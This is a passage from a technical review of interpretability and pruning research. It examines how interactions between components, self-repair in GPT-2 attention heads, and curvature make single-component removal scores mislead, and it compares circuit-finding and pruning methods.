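| Gain from putting one back when both are gone | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The gradient predicts the effect of removing one component exactly, because each function is a straight line in m₁ as long as m₂ stays fixed. But the single effects don't add up to the effect of removing both components. They sum to 0 for the redundant pair and 2 for the joint pair, while removing both lowers each function by 1.

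Integrated gradients give the correct total effect of removing both components because they shrink the two together. When both are scaled to t, the slope with respect to either one is 1 − t for the redundant pair and t for the joint pair, so each component scores 0.5 on average in both cases. This score averages the effect of removing a component while its partner is present (0 for the redundant pair, 1 for the joint pair) with the effect of removing it after its partner is gone (1 for the redundant pair, 0 for the joint pair). A researcher who sees only the 0.5 can't tell whether removing the component will do nothing or destroy the behaviour.

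What the single costs leave out is the interaction, the joint cost minus the two single costs. It is 1 for the redundant pair, −1 for the joint pair and 0 for the additive one. *Conditional Co-Ablation* and Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, extend this to larger sets:

cost of removing a set = sum of the single costs + sum of the interactions of all subsets with two or more members.

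Removing the 26 heads of the IOI circuit involves 26 individual effects on performance and about 67 million interactions. Even measuring every pair might not be enough. If three components are redundant, removing any two of them doesn't reduce performance, and the three-way interaction accounts for the whole drop from removing all three.

### Self-repair

Real models have a more awkward kind of redundancy, in which the substitute becomes active only after the removal. Later components receive a changed input and compute something different in the same run, without any retraining. McGrath and colleagues found in 2023 that removing a layer of a language model could make later layers compensate. They named this the Hydra effect, as Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) recount in *Slaying the Hydra*.

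The IOI circuit's name-copying heads, the Name Movers, are the best-studied case. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the intact GPT-2 small favoured the right name by 2.57 logits. Removing all three Name Movers lowered this margin only to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the Name Movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. To confirm that the backups' response mattered, the experimenters removed the Name Movers while holding the backups at their original outputs, which lowered the margin by another 0.57 logits.

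In the intact network, a perfectly dormant backup and a useless component both have zero gradient and zero removal effect, so no score built from these measurements can tell them apart. *Conditional Co-Ablation* therefore measures the effect of removing each head twice, once with the Name Movers present and once with them removed, and ranks heads by how much the effect increases. This ranking identified the known backups with a score of 0.941, where 0.5 is chance. The best method that used only the intact network, attribution patching with GradDrop, scored 0.665.

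Gradients can also do this if they are taken both before and after the Name Movers are removed. Subtracting the first set of estimates from the second scored 0.938. However, both versions require knowing which heads to remove first. Starting from other sets of three heads that did similar damage lowered the score to 0.40. Evidence beyond this circuit is also weaker. The ranking agreed with directly measured repair in eleven of twelve tests on four mechanisms, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

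Some of the repair comes from heads that normally work against the right answer, rather than from backups. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair after removal of the Name Movers to two such heads. These heads lower the score of a word that earlier layers already predict and that appears in the text. Removing the Name Movers weakens the prediction of the right name, so the two heads suppress that name less, which offsets part of the loss without replacing what the Name Movers did.

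Layer normalisation can partly offset the removal of a component, even when no other component is specialised for doing so. Suppose two heads each write 3 in the direction of the right answer, and the rest of the residual stream has length 8 in other directions. The stream's total length is √(6² + 8²) = 10, and normalisation divides by this length, which leaves an answer signal of 0.6. If one head is removed and the divisor stays at 10, the signal falls to 0.3. But the stream's length also falls, to √(3² + 8²) ≈ 8.5, so the signal is actually 0.35. The smaller divisor offsets about a sixth of the loss.

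Rushing and Nanda (2024) isolated this effect in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* by ablating a head and freezing everything after it except the normalisation factor. Letting that factor change restored a significant part of the logit difference. But this effect explains only a small part of what the backup heads do. With the normalisation factors fixed, the backup heads in *Conditional Co-Ablation* kept about 80% of their growth in importance. They also became easier to identify (0.983 instead of 0.941), because the importance of unrelated heads no longer grew with theirs.

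### Redundancy inside one attention head

Compensation can also occur within a single attention head. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.5 to each of two positions whose value is 1, and almost no weight to a third position whose value is 0. Suppressing the match score of one of the first two positions makes the softmax shift its weight to the other, so the output stays at 1. Suppressing both scores shifts the weight to the third position, and the output falls to 0.

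Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, call this attention self-repair and show why gradients miss it. Let sⱼ be the attention weight on position j, and gⱼ the gradient of the metric with respect to that weight. The gradient with respect to the match score is then

sⱼ × the sum over all other positions k of sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ).

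Positions that carry the same information have the same g, so their terms vanish, and the remaining terms involve positions with almost no weight. Recomputing the softmax exactly after a change to one key would also give zero here, because suppressing one score has no effect. That recomputation does fix a different problem, the saturation that hides a head's firm attention to one position.

Edin and colleagues' method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), changes the backward pass to approximate a joint removal. In that pass only, it divides the match scores by a temperature of 2 before recomputing the softmax, which makes the weights more even. With weights of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 and the same values as before, the gradient for either of the first two positions depends on the product 0.49 × 0.02 ≈ 0.010. At the higher temperature, the weights become 0.45, 0.45 and 0.09, and the product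 is 0.042. The third position's larger weight increases the gradient for the two redundant positions, so they no longer look irrelevant.

GIM also corrects for double counting when two multiplied factors are removed together. In F = m₁m₂ both slopes are 1, so adding them counts the effect of joint removal twice. The same happens when an attention head multiplies a query and a key computed from the same input. With an input of 3, a query weight of 4 and a key weight of 5, the product is 12 × 15 = 180, but the gradient gives a predicted drop of 360 when the input is set to zero. Like relevance patching, GIM halves the gradient for each factor and treats the normalisation divisor as a constant.

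Edin and colleagues found attention self-repair in every input they examined, with an average of between 65 and 1,200 instances per input depending on the model and dataset. Suppressing the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, and the modified gradient came closer to the joint effect than the ordinary gradient did.

On the circuit benchmark MIB, the average area under the faithfulness curve was 2.13 for GIM, 1.56 for integrated gradients and 0.93 for edge attribution patching. These results are hard to interpret because scores above 1 come from circuits that outperform the full model, for example by leaving out attention heads that make the right answer less likely. On the measure that penalises deviations from the full model in either direction, GIM and integrated gradients did about equally well.

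The softmax change also seems to contribute the least of the three. In a related test, Edin and colleagues used GIM to find the words behind Llama-3.2-1B's answers to yes/no questions, then measured how much worse the answers became without those words. Leaving out the softmax change lowered the score from 0.69 to 0.68, while leaving out the halving lowered it to 0.45 and leaving out the constant divisor lowered it to 0.36. The softmax change assumes that all interacting scores change together, an assumption Edin and colleagues call naive.

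### Which methods find which gates

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes circuits as combinations of AND, OR and ADDER gates, which correspond to the joint, redundant and additive pairs. The gates a method recovers depend on whether it starts with the intact run and replaces activations with those from a corrupted input (noising), or starts with the corrupted run and restores the original activations (denoising).

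| Method | Starting from the intact run | Starting from the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| Testing edges one after another | All of AND and ADDER, part of OR | All of OR and ADDER, part of AND |
| Gradient estimates | All of AND and ADDER, none of OR | All of OR and ADDER, none of AND |
| Learned masks | All of AND and ADDER, part of OR | All of OR and ADDER, part of AND |

In the redundant pair, testing edges in sequence finds part of the OR gate. The search deletes the first edge it tests because removing it changes nothing. The other edge is then essential, so the search keeps it. Which edge survives depends on the order of testing. Gradient estimates are computed while both edges are present, so both edges score zero and the whole gate is missed.

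Keeping a behaviour and destroying it therefore require different sets of edges. To reproduce the behaviour, a circuit needs every edge of the AND and ADDER gates but only one edge from each OR gate. Destroying the behaviour requires removing every edge of the OR and ADDER gates, but only one edge from each AND gate. Chen and colleagues recover all three types by running a search from both starting points. Edges that only the noising search finds belong to AND gates, edges that only the denoising search finds belong to OR gates, and edges that both find belong to ADDER gates. The two searches must use matching cutoffs, or some ADDER edges are misclassified.

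A single head's score can differ greatly depending on whether patching starts from the intact or the corrupted run. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues patched GPT-2 small's heads in both directions on the IOI task, using corrupted prompts with three unrelated names. Restoring the Name Mover L9H9 to the corrupted run raised the logit difference by 2.58, more than any other head did. Removing it from the intact run lowered the logit difference by only 0.29, ranking it twelfth. Nine heads that supply information about the repeated name showed the opposite pattern. All nine ranked in the top 26 by removal, but only one did by restoration, because the corrupted prompt has no repeated name to detect.

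Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues prove that the cost of removing a component minus the gain from restoring it is exactly its interaction with the rest of the network. This interaction equals

δᵀ H̄ β,

where δ is the change in the component's output between the two inputs, β is the change in everything that bypasses the component, and H̄ is the averaged matrix of second derivatives of the metric. The error of a gradient estimate for one component has δ on both sides, so a component with no such error can still interact strongly with the others.

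The problem can go unnoticed when the two prompts hardly differ, because δ and β in the formula are then small. On a subject-verb agreement task, where the prompts differ in one word, the rankings by removal and by restoration had a correlation of 0.996 in GPT-2 small. On the IOI task with unrelated names, the correlation was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. Interactions are also rare in the compiled transformers that researchers use to test circuit-finding methods. In 99 of 129 such programs, they were practically zero for every component and every pair of inputs, so good results on those programs are weak evidence about redundancy in trained models.

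Trained heads don't fit the gates neatly either. Four of the eight backup heads behave like Name Movers, and restoring each of these four has a larger effect than removing it, as it would in an OR gate. But three of them have about the same effect with or without the Name Movers, so their redundancy is not with the Name Movers. L11H2, a backup head outside this group, showed the clearest change. It lowered the logit difference by 0.36 in the intact network and raised it by 0.24 without the Name Movers.

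### Learning which sets to remove

JuntaLearner, which Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues presented in October 2026, scores sets of attention heads instead of single ones. It can't try every set, so it learns which ones are worth trying. Each head has a number that governs how likely the method is to draw it, and training repeats three steps:

1. Add random noise to all the numbers and take the k heads with the highest results. Do this several times to get several sets.
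2. Patch all the heads in each set together and measure the effect on the logit difference.
3. Use gradients to raise the numbers of heads that increase the effect.

In the forward pass, each head is either fully patched or left unpatched. A straight-through estimator treats this choice as continuous only in the backward pass. The set size k starts large so that redundant heads can appear in the same set, then shrinks during training to separate the heads that matter from those that only appeared alongside them. The final ranking comes from the gradients recorded during training.

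JuntaLearner can also hold some later heads at their original values so they can't compensate. In GPT-2 small, patching the Name Movers as a group had an effect of 0.14, compared with 0.74 for the backups, which makes the backups look far more important. When the experimenters averaged over many choices of heads to hold fixed, the effects were 1.16 for the Name Movers and 0.60 for the backups.

JuntaLearner lets the user choose whether to search for sets of components that destroy a behaviour or sets that preserve it. To destroy a behaviour, it patches the set in a normal run and looks for the largest loss. To preserve one, it restores the set in a corrupted run and looks for the largest recovery. It can also combine the goals by optimising a smooth version of the smaller of the loss and the recovery. In the experiments, training for destruction alone did at least as well as either way of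 combining the goals.

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues tested the rankings on five tasks in each of three models, the largest being Llama-3.1-8B. They scored how well the top heads kept the behaviour when all others were patched, how far patching the top heads destroyed it, and how much of that damage remained after subtracting the average damage to other tasks. The scores give more weight to small circuits, and 1 is the maximum:

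| Ranking of heads | Destroying | Keeping | Destroying, minus damage to other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Exact patching of single heads, signed | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Exact patching of single heads, by size | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Edge attribution patching, signed | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Integrated gradients, signed | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

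JuntaLearner clearly beats the gradient estimates but performs about as well as exact patching of single heads. A much simpler change, ranking heads by signed effect instead of by the size of the effect, mattered more. It puts heads that oppose the right answer at the bottom and raised scores by 0.07 to 0.09. With settings tuned to each task and goal, JuntaLearner reached 0.67, 0.61 and 0.54, but the experimenters chose those settings using the same scores they report, which inflates the results.

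Comparing different versions of JuntaLearner gives better evidence that sets matter. In every model, starting with large sets of heads and shrinking them during training improved all three scores over training on single heads throughout. Holding every eligible later head fixed lowered all three scores in GPT-2 and Llama. On the slowest task in Llama-3.1-8B, JuntaLearner took 14 to 16 minutes, while patching every head took 97, but on the two smaller models it was two to eight times slower than exact patching.

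Reporting separate scores reveals failures that a single score would hide. In Qwen3-1.7B, removing the heads that signed integrated gradients ranked highest destroyed the target behaviour about as well as removing the best methods' choices on four of five tasks. On three tasks, however, it damaged the other tasks more than the target. The method kept selecting the same heads for different tasks, so those heads are probably general-purpose. Matryoshka attribution, which learns a mask by training to keep a behaviour, had the best worst-case score for keeping it, but JuntaLearner destroyed the behaviour more effectively in twelve of fifteen cases.

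*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (Li, Khargonekar and Shen, 2026) reports a milder version of this conflict in Pythia-410M. The study measured how the counts of two letters in the prompt changed the model's preference between two answer words, and selected attention heads by testing how well whole sets removed and recovered that effect. For three of four letter arrangements, the selected sets recovered 0.08 to 0.11 more of the effect than a baseline selected for sensitivity alone, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, but removed 0.02 to 0.05 less of it.

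### When patching and deletion disagree

*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) shows that patching and deletion can lead to opposite conclusions even without redundancy or self-repair, when the components' contributions simply add up. Suppose a network decides by the sign of the sum of two components. On input A each contributes 1, and on input B each contributes −0.5, so the sums are 2 and −1. Patching one component's value from A into the run on B changes the sum from −1 to 0.5, which flips the decision. Deleting that component instead changes the sum to −0.5, which leaves the decision the same.

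Patching a component changes the sum by the difference between its contributions on the two inputs, while deleting it removes only its contribution on the current input. Either change can be large when the other is small. A patch inserts evidence for the opposite answer and a deletion only takes evidence away, so a component can be sufficient to flip a decision without being necessary for it.

Khemais observed this in a small transformer trained on a synthetic memory task. The network received key-value pairs, then a marker and a key, and had to return the right value. Marker A meant that the displayed key was the true one, while marker B meant that the network first had to undo a fixed scrambling of the keys. Patching the output of the first MLP layer from one format into the other flipped 85% of answers. Removing a few directions from the same layer's weights, estimated from the differences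 between the formats, left 57% of answers correct. This ablation was less drastic than removing the whole layer, so part of the layer's role may have survived.

In another of these networks, a larger removal undid the damage of a smaller one. Ablating one head made the network unscramble keys even when marker A indicated that they should be left alone, and it gave the corresponding wrong answer on 93% of those inputs. Ablating the MLP in the same layer as well brought format A back to 99.7% correct, but the network then failed on format B, where it treated scrambled keys as if they were not scrambled 97.7% of the time. Neither the head's single score nor a sum of single scores could have predicted this reversal.

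### Monotonic circuits and proofs

Many searches assume that adding components to a faithful circuit can't make it unfaithful. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, call a test of faithfulness monotonic if every circuit that passes still passes after any addition. Experiments on language models give good reason to doubt that ordinary tests are monotonic. In Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues' experiments, patching the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but patching all 144 heads of GPT-2 small lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads raised the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but lowered it by 1.08 when the circuit was patched.

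If the test isn't monotonic, a search that deletes one component at a time can get stuck. For example, suppose a network has three components that output x, y and y, each either 0 or 1, and combines them by exclusive or, which returns 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The two copies of y cancel, so the network returns x. Deleting either copy breaks it, but deleting both leaves it correct. A search that tries single deletions keeps all three components, although the x component alone would be enough. Hadad and colleagues prove that if the test is monotonic, one pass of single deletions always ends with a circuit from which no component or group of components can be removed.

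They build a test with this property from a verifier, a program that computes guaranteed bounds on a neural network's output. The verifier takes the full network and the circuit and proves that their outputs never differ by more than a set tolerance. One version of the proof covers every input in a continuous region around the chosen examples. Another covers every replacement value that the removed components could take on inputs from such a region. This answers the objection that a circuit's faithfulness depends on an arbitrary replacement value. Requiring both proofs makes the test monotonic if the region for replacement values includes the region for inputs and values from different inputs can be combined freely.

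In the experiments, only 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits that passed an ordinary check on samples stayed within the tolerance over the whole input region, depending on the dataset. All the circuits from the provable method did, and they were only slightly larger. For handwritten digits, for example, the average size rose from 12.6 neurons to 15.8, while the search time rose from 0.3 seconds to ten minutes.

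All of these results come from small image classifiers used in the verification literature, and the components are single neurons or convolutional filters. Average circuit sizes ranged from 5 to 66 components, and the slowest searches took about 90 minutes each. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art models, so no comparable guarantee exists for a circuit in a large language model.

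Deleting a circuit may also fail to remove a behaviour even when the circuit is proven to be faithful and minimal. In a redundant pair, each component alone is a minimal faithful circuit, but deleting only one leaves the behaviour intact. Removing the behaviour requires deleting what Hadad and colleagues call a blocking set, a group of components whose removal leaves no faithful circuit. A redundant pair's only blocking set contains both components, whereas either member of a joint pair is a blocking set by itself. Under a monotonic test, the smallest blocking set is the smallest group that shares at least one component with every faithful circuit, so finding it requires accounting for all of those circuits. Hadad and colleagues searched only for blocking sets of at most three components, while GPT-2 small has eleven Name Movers and known backups.

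## What has pruning shown about predicting the damage from removal?

Engineers who prune a network want to delete hundreds or thousands of its parts and keep it working. Since the late 1980s, they have chosen which parts to delete using quick estimates of the damage each deletion would do. One of the earliest estimates is almost identical to attribution patching, and its inventors encountered some of the same problems.

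### A gate on every unit

Mozer and Smolensky (1989), in *Skeletonization*, defined a unit's relevance as the network's error without the unit minus its error with it. Measuring this takes a full pass through the training data for each unit. To avoid that, they imagined multiplying the unit's output by a strength α, where 1 is normal and 0 is deleted, and used the derivative of the error E:

relevance ≈ −∂E/∂α, taken at α = 1.

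Like attribution patching, this assumes that the slope stays roughly constant all the way to deletion. Mozer and Smolensky never changed α, whereas later methods such as hard concrete masks train it.

Mozer and Smolensky's estimate failed at first because they applied it to trained networks, where the output o is close to the target t. The slope of the squared error (t − o)² with respect to α is −2(t − o) × ∂o/∂α, which shrinks towards zero as o approaches t, however strongly the unit affects the output. Attribution patching fails in the same way when it uses the KL divergence. Mozer and Smolensky kept the squared error for training but computed relevance from the absolute error |t − o|, whose slope doesn't shrink as the output approaches the target.

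Absolute error and squared error ranked the hidden units differently in a network that had learned a rule with one exception. The rule was that the output should be on when inputs A and B are both on, and the exception was that it should also be on when all four inputs are off. One hidden unit handled the rule and the other handled the exception. The absolute error gave the rule unit a relevance of 1.49 and the exception unit 0.17. The squared error gave them 0.029 and 0.033, so pruning by that score would have deleted the rule unit first. The exception unit scored higher on squared error because the network had learned the exception last, so the exception had the largest remaining error and therefore the largest gradient.

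Changing the error function did not correct for curvature between α = 1 and α = 0. In another test, one of four inputs determined the right answer. Its measured relevance was 5.36 and its estimated relevance only 0.46, but the estimate still ranked it far above the other three. The procedure needed only the ranking, because it deleted only the lowest-ranked unit before retraining the network and recomputing the scores.

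### Curvature instead of slope

Le Cun, Denker and Solla (1989), in *Optimal Brain Damage*, took the vanishing gradient for granted and used second derivatives. If each weight uᵢ changes by δuᵢ, the error changes by

Σ gᵢ δuᵢ + ½ Σ hᵢᵢ δuᵢ² + ½ Σ hᵢⱼ δuᵢ δuⱼ (over pairs with i ≠ j) + higher-order terms,

where the g's are first derivatives and the h's second derivatives. Three assumptions leave only the second sum. Training has converged, so every gᵢ is zero. The error is nearly quadratic, so the higher-order terms are negligible. And deletions don't interact, so the cross terms hᵢⱼ drop out. Deleting weight k means changing it by −uₖ, which gives its score, or saliency:

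½ hₖₖ uₖ².

The cross terms were dropped to save computation. The network in the experiments, which recognized handwritten digits, had 2,578 adjustable parameters and therefore more than six million second derivatives. Computing only the diagonal ones takes about as much work as computing the gradient.

Le Cun and colleagues compared the sum of the saliencies with the actual rise in error as they deleted parameters. The two agreed well for the first 800 or so deletions, about 30% of the parameters. After that, the actual error rose faster than predicted. They attributed this to the neglected cross terms, which matter more as deletions accumulate, and the higher-order terms, which matter more for large weights.

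An example with two weights shows how cross terms affect the damage. Suppose both weights equal 1 at a minimum of the error, and the curvature matrix is [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]]. Each saliency is ½ × 1 × 1² = 0.5, so the predicted damage from deleting both is 1.0. The true damage is ½ × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 1) = 1.9, because the interaction between the weights adds 0.9. If the off-diagonal entries were −0.9 instead, deleting both weights would increase the error by only 0.1, although deleting either one alone would still increase it by 0.5.

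### Letting the other weights adapt

Hassibi and Stork (1993), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, kept the whole curvature matrix H. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, also changes what the score measures. It calculates how small the damage from deleting a weight can be if all the other weights may change to make up for it:

damage = w² / (2 × the weight's diagonal entry in H⁻¹).

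In the example, each diagonal entry of H⁻¹ is 1 / (1 − 0.9²) ≈ 5.26, so the damage is about 0.095. The damage is this low only if the other weight grows from 1 to 1.9.

| Deletion | Sum of original saliencies | Actual rise in error |
|---|---|---|
| One weight, the other fixed | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both weights | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| One weight, the other adapts | 0.5 | 0.095 |
| Then the adapted weight as well | 0.5 | 1.805 |

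Both 0.5 and 0.095 are correct damages for deleting the same weight. The first is the damage when the other weights stay fixed, which matters to an interpretability researcher studying a component's role. It includes the effect of self-repair, because self-repair changes no weights. The second is the damage after the other weights have adapted, which matters to an engineer who wants a smaller network. Low damage after adaptation is not evidence that the weight was unused before deletion.

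Adaptation doesn't make both weights dispensable. The surviving weight has grown to 1.9 to compensate for the first deletion, so deleting it too raises the loss by ½ × 1.9² = 1.805. The total increase from both deletions is again 1.9.

Hassibi and Stork report that every problem they investigated had large off-diagonal curvature, so the diagonal assumption was wrong in all of them. In a nine-weight network that computes XOR, deleting either the smallest weight or the one with the lowest Optimal Brain Damage score left a network that no further training could bring back to zero error. Optimal Brain Surgeon deleted a different weight, adjusted the rest, and kept the error at zero. These networks were very small, however, and the method needs the inverse of a matrix with one row and one column per weight, which means 10¹⁸ entries for a billion weights.

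### Checking scores against exhaustive deletion

In *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) compared several scores that estimate the damage from removing a feature map with the damage measured by removing it. They took VGG-16, an image classifier trained to recognise bird species, deleted each of its 4,224 feature maps in turn, and recorded the change in loss. They called the ranking of feature maps by this change the oracle.

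Their own score is the gradient times the activation, as in skeletonization, but with the absolute value taken for each example before averaging. This avoids the vanishing gradient without a new error function. If the product is +0.3 on one image and −0.3 on another, the products average to zero, but their absolute values average to 0.3. Strictly, the score then measures how much individual predictions depend on the feature map, not the change in average loss.

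Within layers, the new score's rank correlation with the oracle averaged 0.73, compared with 0.59 for Optimal Brain Damage and 0.27 for the size of the weights. Across the whole network, the new score's correlation fell to 0.14 because its scores had different scales in different layers. Dividing each layer's scores by their overall size brought it back to 0.73. The ordering of methods was different on AlexNet, another image classifier, trained on the ImageNet dataset. There, Optimal Brain Damage reached 0.72 across layers, while the new score reached 0.55 even after rescaling.

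The rescaling also treats all layers as equally important overall, which turned out to be a poor assumption for newer architectures. Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019), in *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, repeated the comparison with a revised score, the squared product of each gate's gradient and its value. These are the rank correlations with measured importance across all layers:

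| Score | VGG11-BN | ResNet-101 | DenseNet-201 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised score, 2019 | 0.999 | 0.965 | 0.932 |
| Score from 2016 | 0.968 | 0.287 | 0.472 |
| Size of the weights | 0.812 | 0.587 | 0.300 |

The revised score's success depends heavily on where the gate is placed. In the smaller ResNet-18, each block applies batch normalisation, which rescales every channel to a standard spread. For the first convolution in each block, the score's correlation with the oracle was 0.955 when the gate came after this step and 0.275 when it came before. This is probably because normalisation undoes any partial weakening. Halving a channel before normalisation leaves the normalised output unchanged, whereas setting it to zero removes its information. The slope and curvature at full strength are therefore close to zero regardless of the effect of deletion, which is consistent with a second-order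 score's correlation of only 0.376 in the same position.

### Why a perfect single-part ranking isn't enough

Even a score that matched the oracle exactly would describe only deletions from the intact network, and each pruning step changes the network. Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues pruned ResNet-18 without retraining and compared rankings computed once with rankings updated after every step. The fixed rankings did clearly worse, including the one from an oracle built from exact deletions.

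The two-weight example shows why. If the first weight is deleted and the second stays at 1, deleting the second raises the loss by 1.4 instead of 0.5. The network is no longer at a minimum, so the gradient is nonzero and accounts for 0.9 of this increase. Recomputing the Optimal Brain Damage score at this point wouldn't reveal the change, because the formula assumes the gradient is zero. The score has to be recomputed after retraining, as in the original procedure.

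Updating the scores during pruning also helped when retraining followed. Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues removed 10,000 neurons from ResNet-101 in a single step, retrained it, and got an error of 25.3% on ImageNet. Removing 100 at a time, with new scores and some training between steps, gave 24.6%. Pruning in a single step is a crude shortcut, but its error was only 0.7 percentage points higher. Deleting one part at a time with an up-to-date ranking can come close to the best possible choice. The same researchers tried every combination of filters in the first layer of a small network, and for small numbers of deletions the best combination was not much better than the one chosen by deleting filters step by step.

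The 2016 experiments showed another problem with exact effects. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues kept higher accuracy by first deleting the feature maps whose removal changed the loss least in either direction than by first deleting those whose removal lowered it. They attribute this to large changes making the network unstable as they accumulate, even when each one looks beneficial alone. Rankings that kept the sign of the change did better in the JuntaLearner experiments, but the goal there was to find the heads that support one particular answer.

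In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) applied the gate derivative to transformers. They first deleted attention heads one at a time from an English-to-French translation model. Of the 96 deletions in the encoder's self-attention layers, only eight changed translation quality significantly, and four of those improved it. Taken at face value, this suggests that more than nine tenths of these heads are dispensable.

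They then deleted multiple heads at once from across the model, in order of the average absolute derivative of the loss with respect to each head's gate. They could delete about 20% of the heads in the translation model without noticeable harm, and about 40% in BERT, a language model they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Deleting more heads than this sharply reduced performance.

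Oddly, the gradient ranking worked better than a ranking by the measured effect of deleting each head. The gradient can't predict the effect of a single deletion better than measuring it does. The measured effects were probably too small to rank reliably, since most were indistinguishable from zero, whereas the gradient score counts each head's influence on every example even when those influences cancel in the average.

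### Recovery by retraining

Pruning papers usually report how well a network performs after retraining, which is a poor measure of the damage done by the deletions themselves. Le Cun and colleagues could delete about 1,500 parameters, 60% of the total, with almost no loss of performance after retraining, but their prediction of the immediate damage became inaccurate at about half that number.

Retraining can also make a good score look hardly better than a bad one. When Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues pruned AlexNet with 100 training updates between pruning steps, their score beat random selection by 0% to 4% at equal computation, and by 1% to 10% at equal numbers of deleted feature maps. Both methods did better with 1,000 updates. Five more passes through the training data raised the accuracy of a heavily pruned VGG-16 from 77.8% to 84.5%, compared with 89.3% for the unpruned network.

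Much pruning research nevertheless assumes that the deletions leaving the lowest loss before retraining give the best network after retraining. *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?* (2024) treats this as a hypothesis and judges it by the correlation between training loss right after deletion and test performance after retraining. There are known reasons why a low loss after deletion might not lead to good performance after retraining. The exclusive-or network never recovered from the wrong deletion. In a follow-up to Optimal Brain Surgeon, Hassibi, Stork and colleagues explain why retraining a heavily pruned network may make it perform worse.

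### Pruning large language models

Retraining a large language model takes a lot of compute, so many methods prune it in one pass. SparseGPT adapts Optimal Brain Surgeon to this setting by treating each layer separately, which keeps the matrices manageable. It works through a weight matrix in a fixed order and offsets each deletion by adjusting weights that it hasn't reached yet, so deletions near the end have few weights left to offset them. *ROSE* (2026) runs a trial pruning to estimate where the losses will be largest, using each weight's size and the activations it receives, and then processes those parts of the matrix first.

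*Attribution-Guided and Coverage-Maximized Pruning for Structural MoE Compression* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct recent comparison between predictors of damage and the damage measured after deletion. It studies mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small subnetworks (experts) and a router sends each token to a few of them. The researchers deleted experts from Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B one at a time and measured the change in the model's prediction loss. How often the router chose an expert, and how much weight it gave the expert, only weakly predicted the damage. Deleting some frequently used experts did hardly any damage, and deleting others improved the model. Within a layer, the average sizes of an expert's weights, activations and gradients had no meaningful relation to the damage.

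The product of gradient and activation did much better, with a correlation of 0.959 between estimated and actual effects, and a second-order score reached 1.000. But both figures are for a different loss, which compares the layer's output with its original output. If that loss is a squared difference, it is exactly quadratic in an expert's strength, so a second-order estimate has to be perfect. The figures show that the scores capture an expert's contribution to its own layer, but they don't account for what later layers do with the change.

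The near-perfect score also made little difference to final accuracy. After pruning, compression to four bits per weight and fine-tuning, it raised average accuracy from 60.9% to 62.1% but took about 17 times the computation. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell slightly. The main advantage of the first-order score is its speed. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 6,144 experts, it took about 5 GPU hours, compared with 130 for deleting each expert in turn.

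An expert's importance is also a poor guide to how much of it the model needs. Ding and colleagues found that removing certain experts completely did noticeable damage, but restoring a small fraction of their channels undid most of it. They therefore score channels as well. Accuracy on GSM8K was 58.2% when they kept the channels with the largest activations, 46.3% with activation times gradient, 41.5% with weight times gradient and 25.9% with weight size alone. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the accuracies were all within about two points of each other. Because they fine-tuned the models before testing, the results may depend as much on which channels are easiest to retrain as on which deletions do the least immediate harm.

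The data used to compute the scores can matter even more than the formula, because a part that seems unimportant on web text may be essential for arithmetic. After Ding and colleagues removed a quarter of the channels, the same model solved 61.1% of the GSM8K problems when they had computed the scores on GSM8K training examples, and 9.2% when they had used ordinary web text.

None of this removes the problem of joint deletion, as some recent papers acknowledge. *GLASS* (2025), which switches off neurons in language models while they run, uses a first-order score but describes it as a heuristic for ranking neurons, because the method removes many at once. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) uses first-order scores to find the weights behind a particular behaviour, then deletes all the selected weights together without recomputing the scores. Any interaction between those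 weights, like the 0.9 in the two-weight example, doesn't affect the selection and appears only when the pruned model runs.

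## Does a learned mask still work once it is rounded to zeros and ones?

Scores for individual components leave out how the components interact, even when every score is exact. Mask learning avoids this by training all the masks together, so each component's gradient depends on the current masks of the others. But training usually ends with masks between zero and one, and rounding them to zeros and ones produces a different network that may not work.

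### How Edge Pruning learns a mask

In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) treat circuit discovery as an optimisation problem. They look for the circuit whose predictions are closest to the full model's, measured by KL divergence, among all circuits that leave out at least a given share of the edges. Their method, Edge Pruning, freezes the model's weights and gives each edge a trainable mask z. As before, a mask of 1 keeps the edge and a mask of 0 replaces it, here with the source's output on a corrupted prompt.

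Each component adds up its own mixture of earlier outputs, so the components can no longer share a single residual stream. Edge Pruning stores all the earlier outputs separately, which takes more memory.

During training, the masks are random. Edge Pruning draws them from the hard concrete distribution, which has one trainable number per edge, log α:

1. Draw u uniformly between 0 and 1.
2. Compute s = sigmoid(⅔ × log(u / (1 − u)) + log α).
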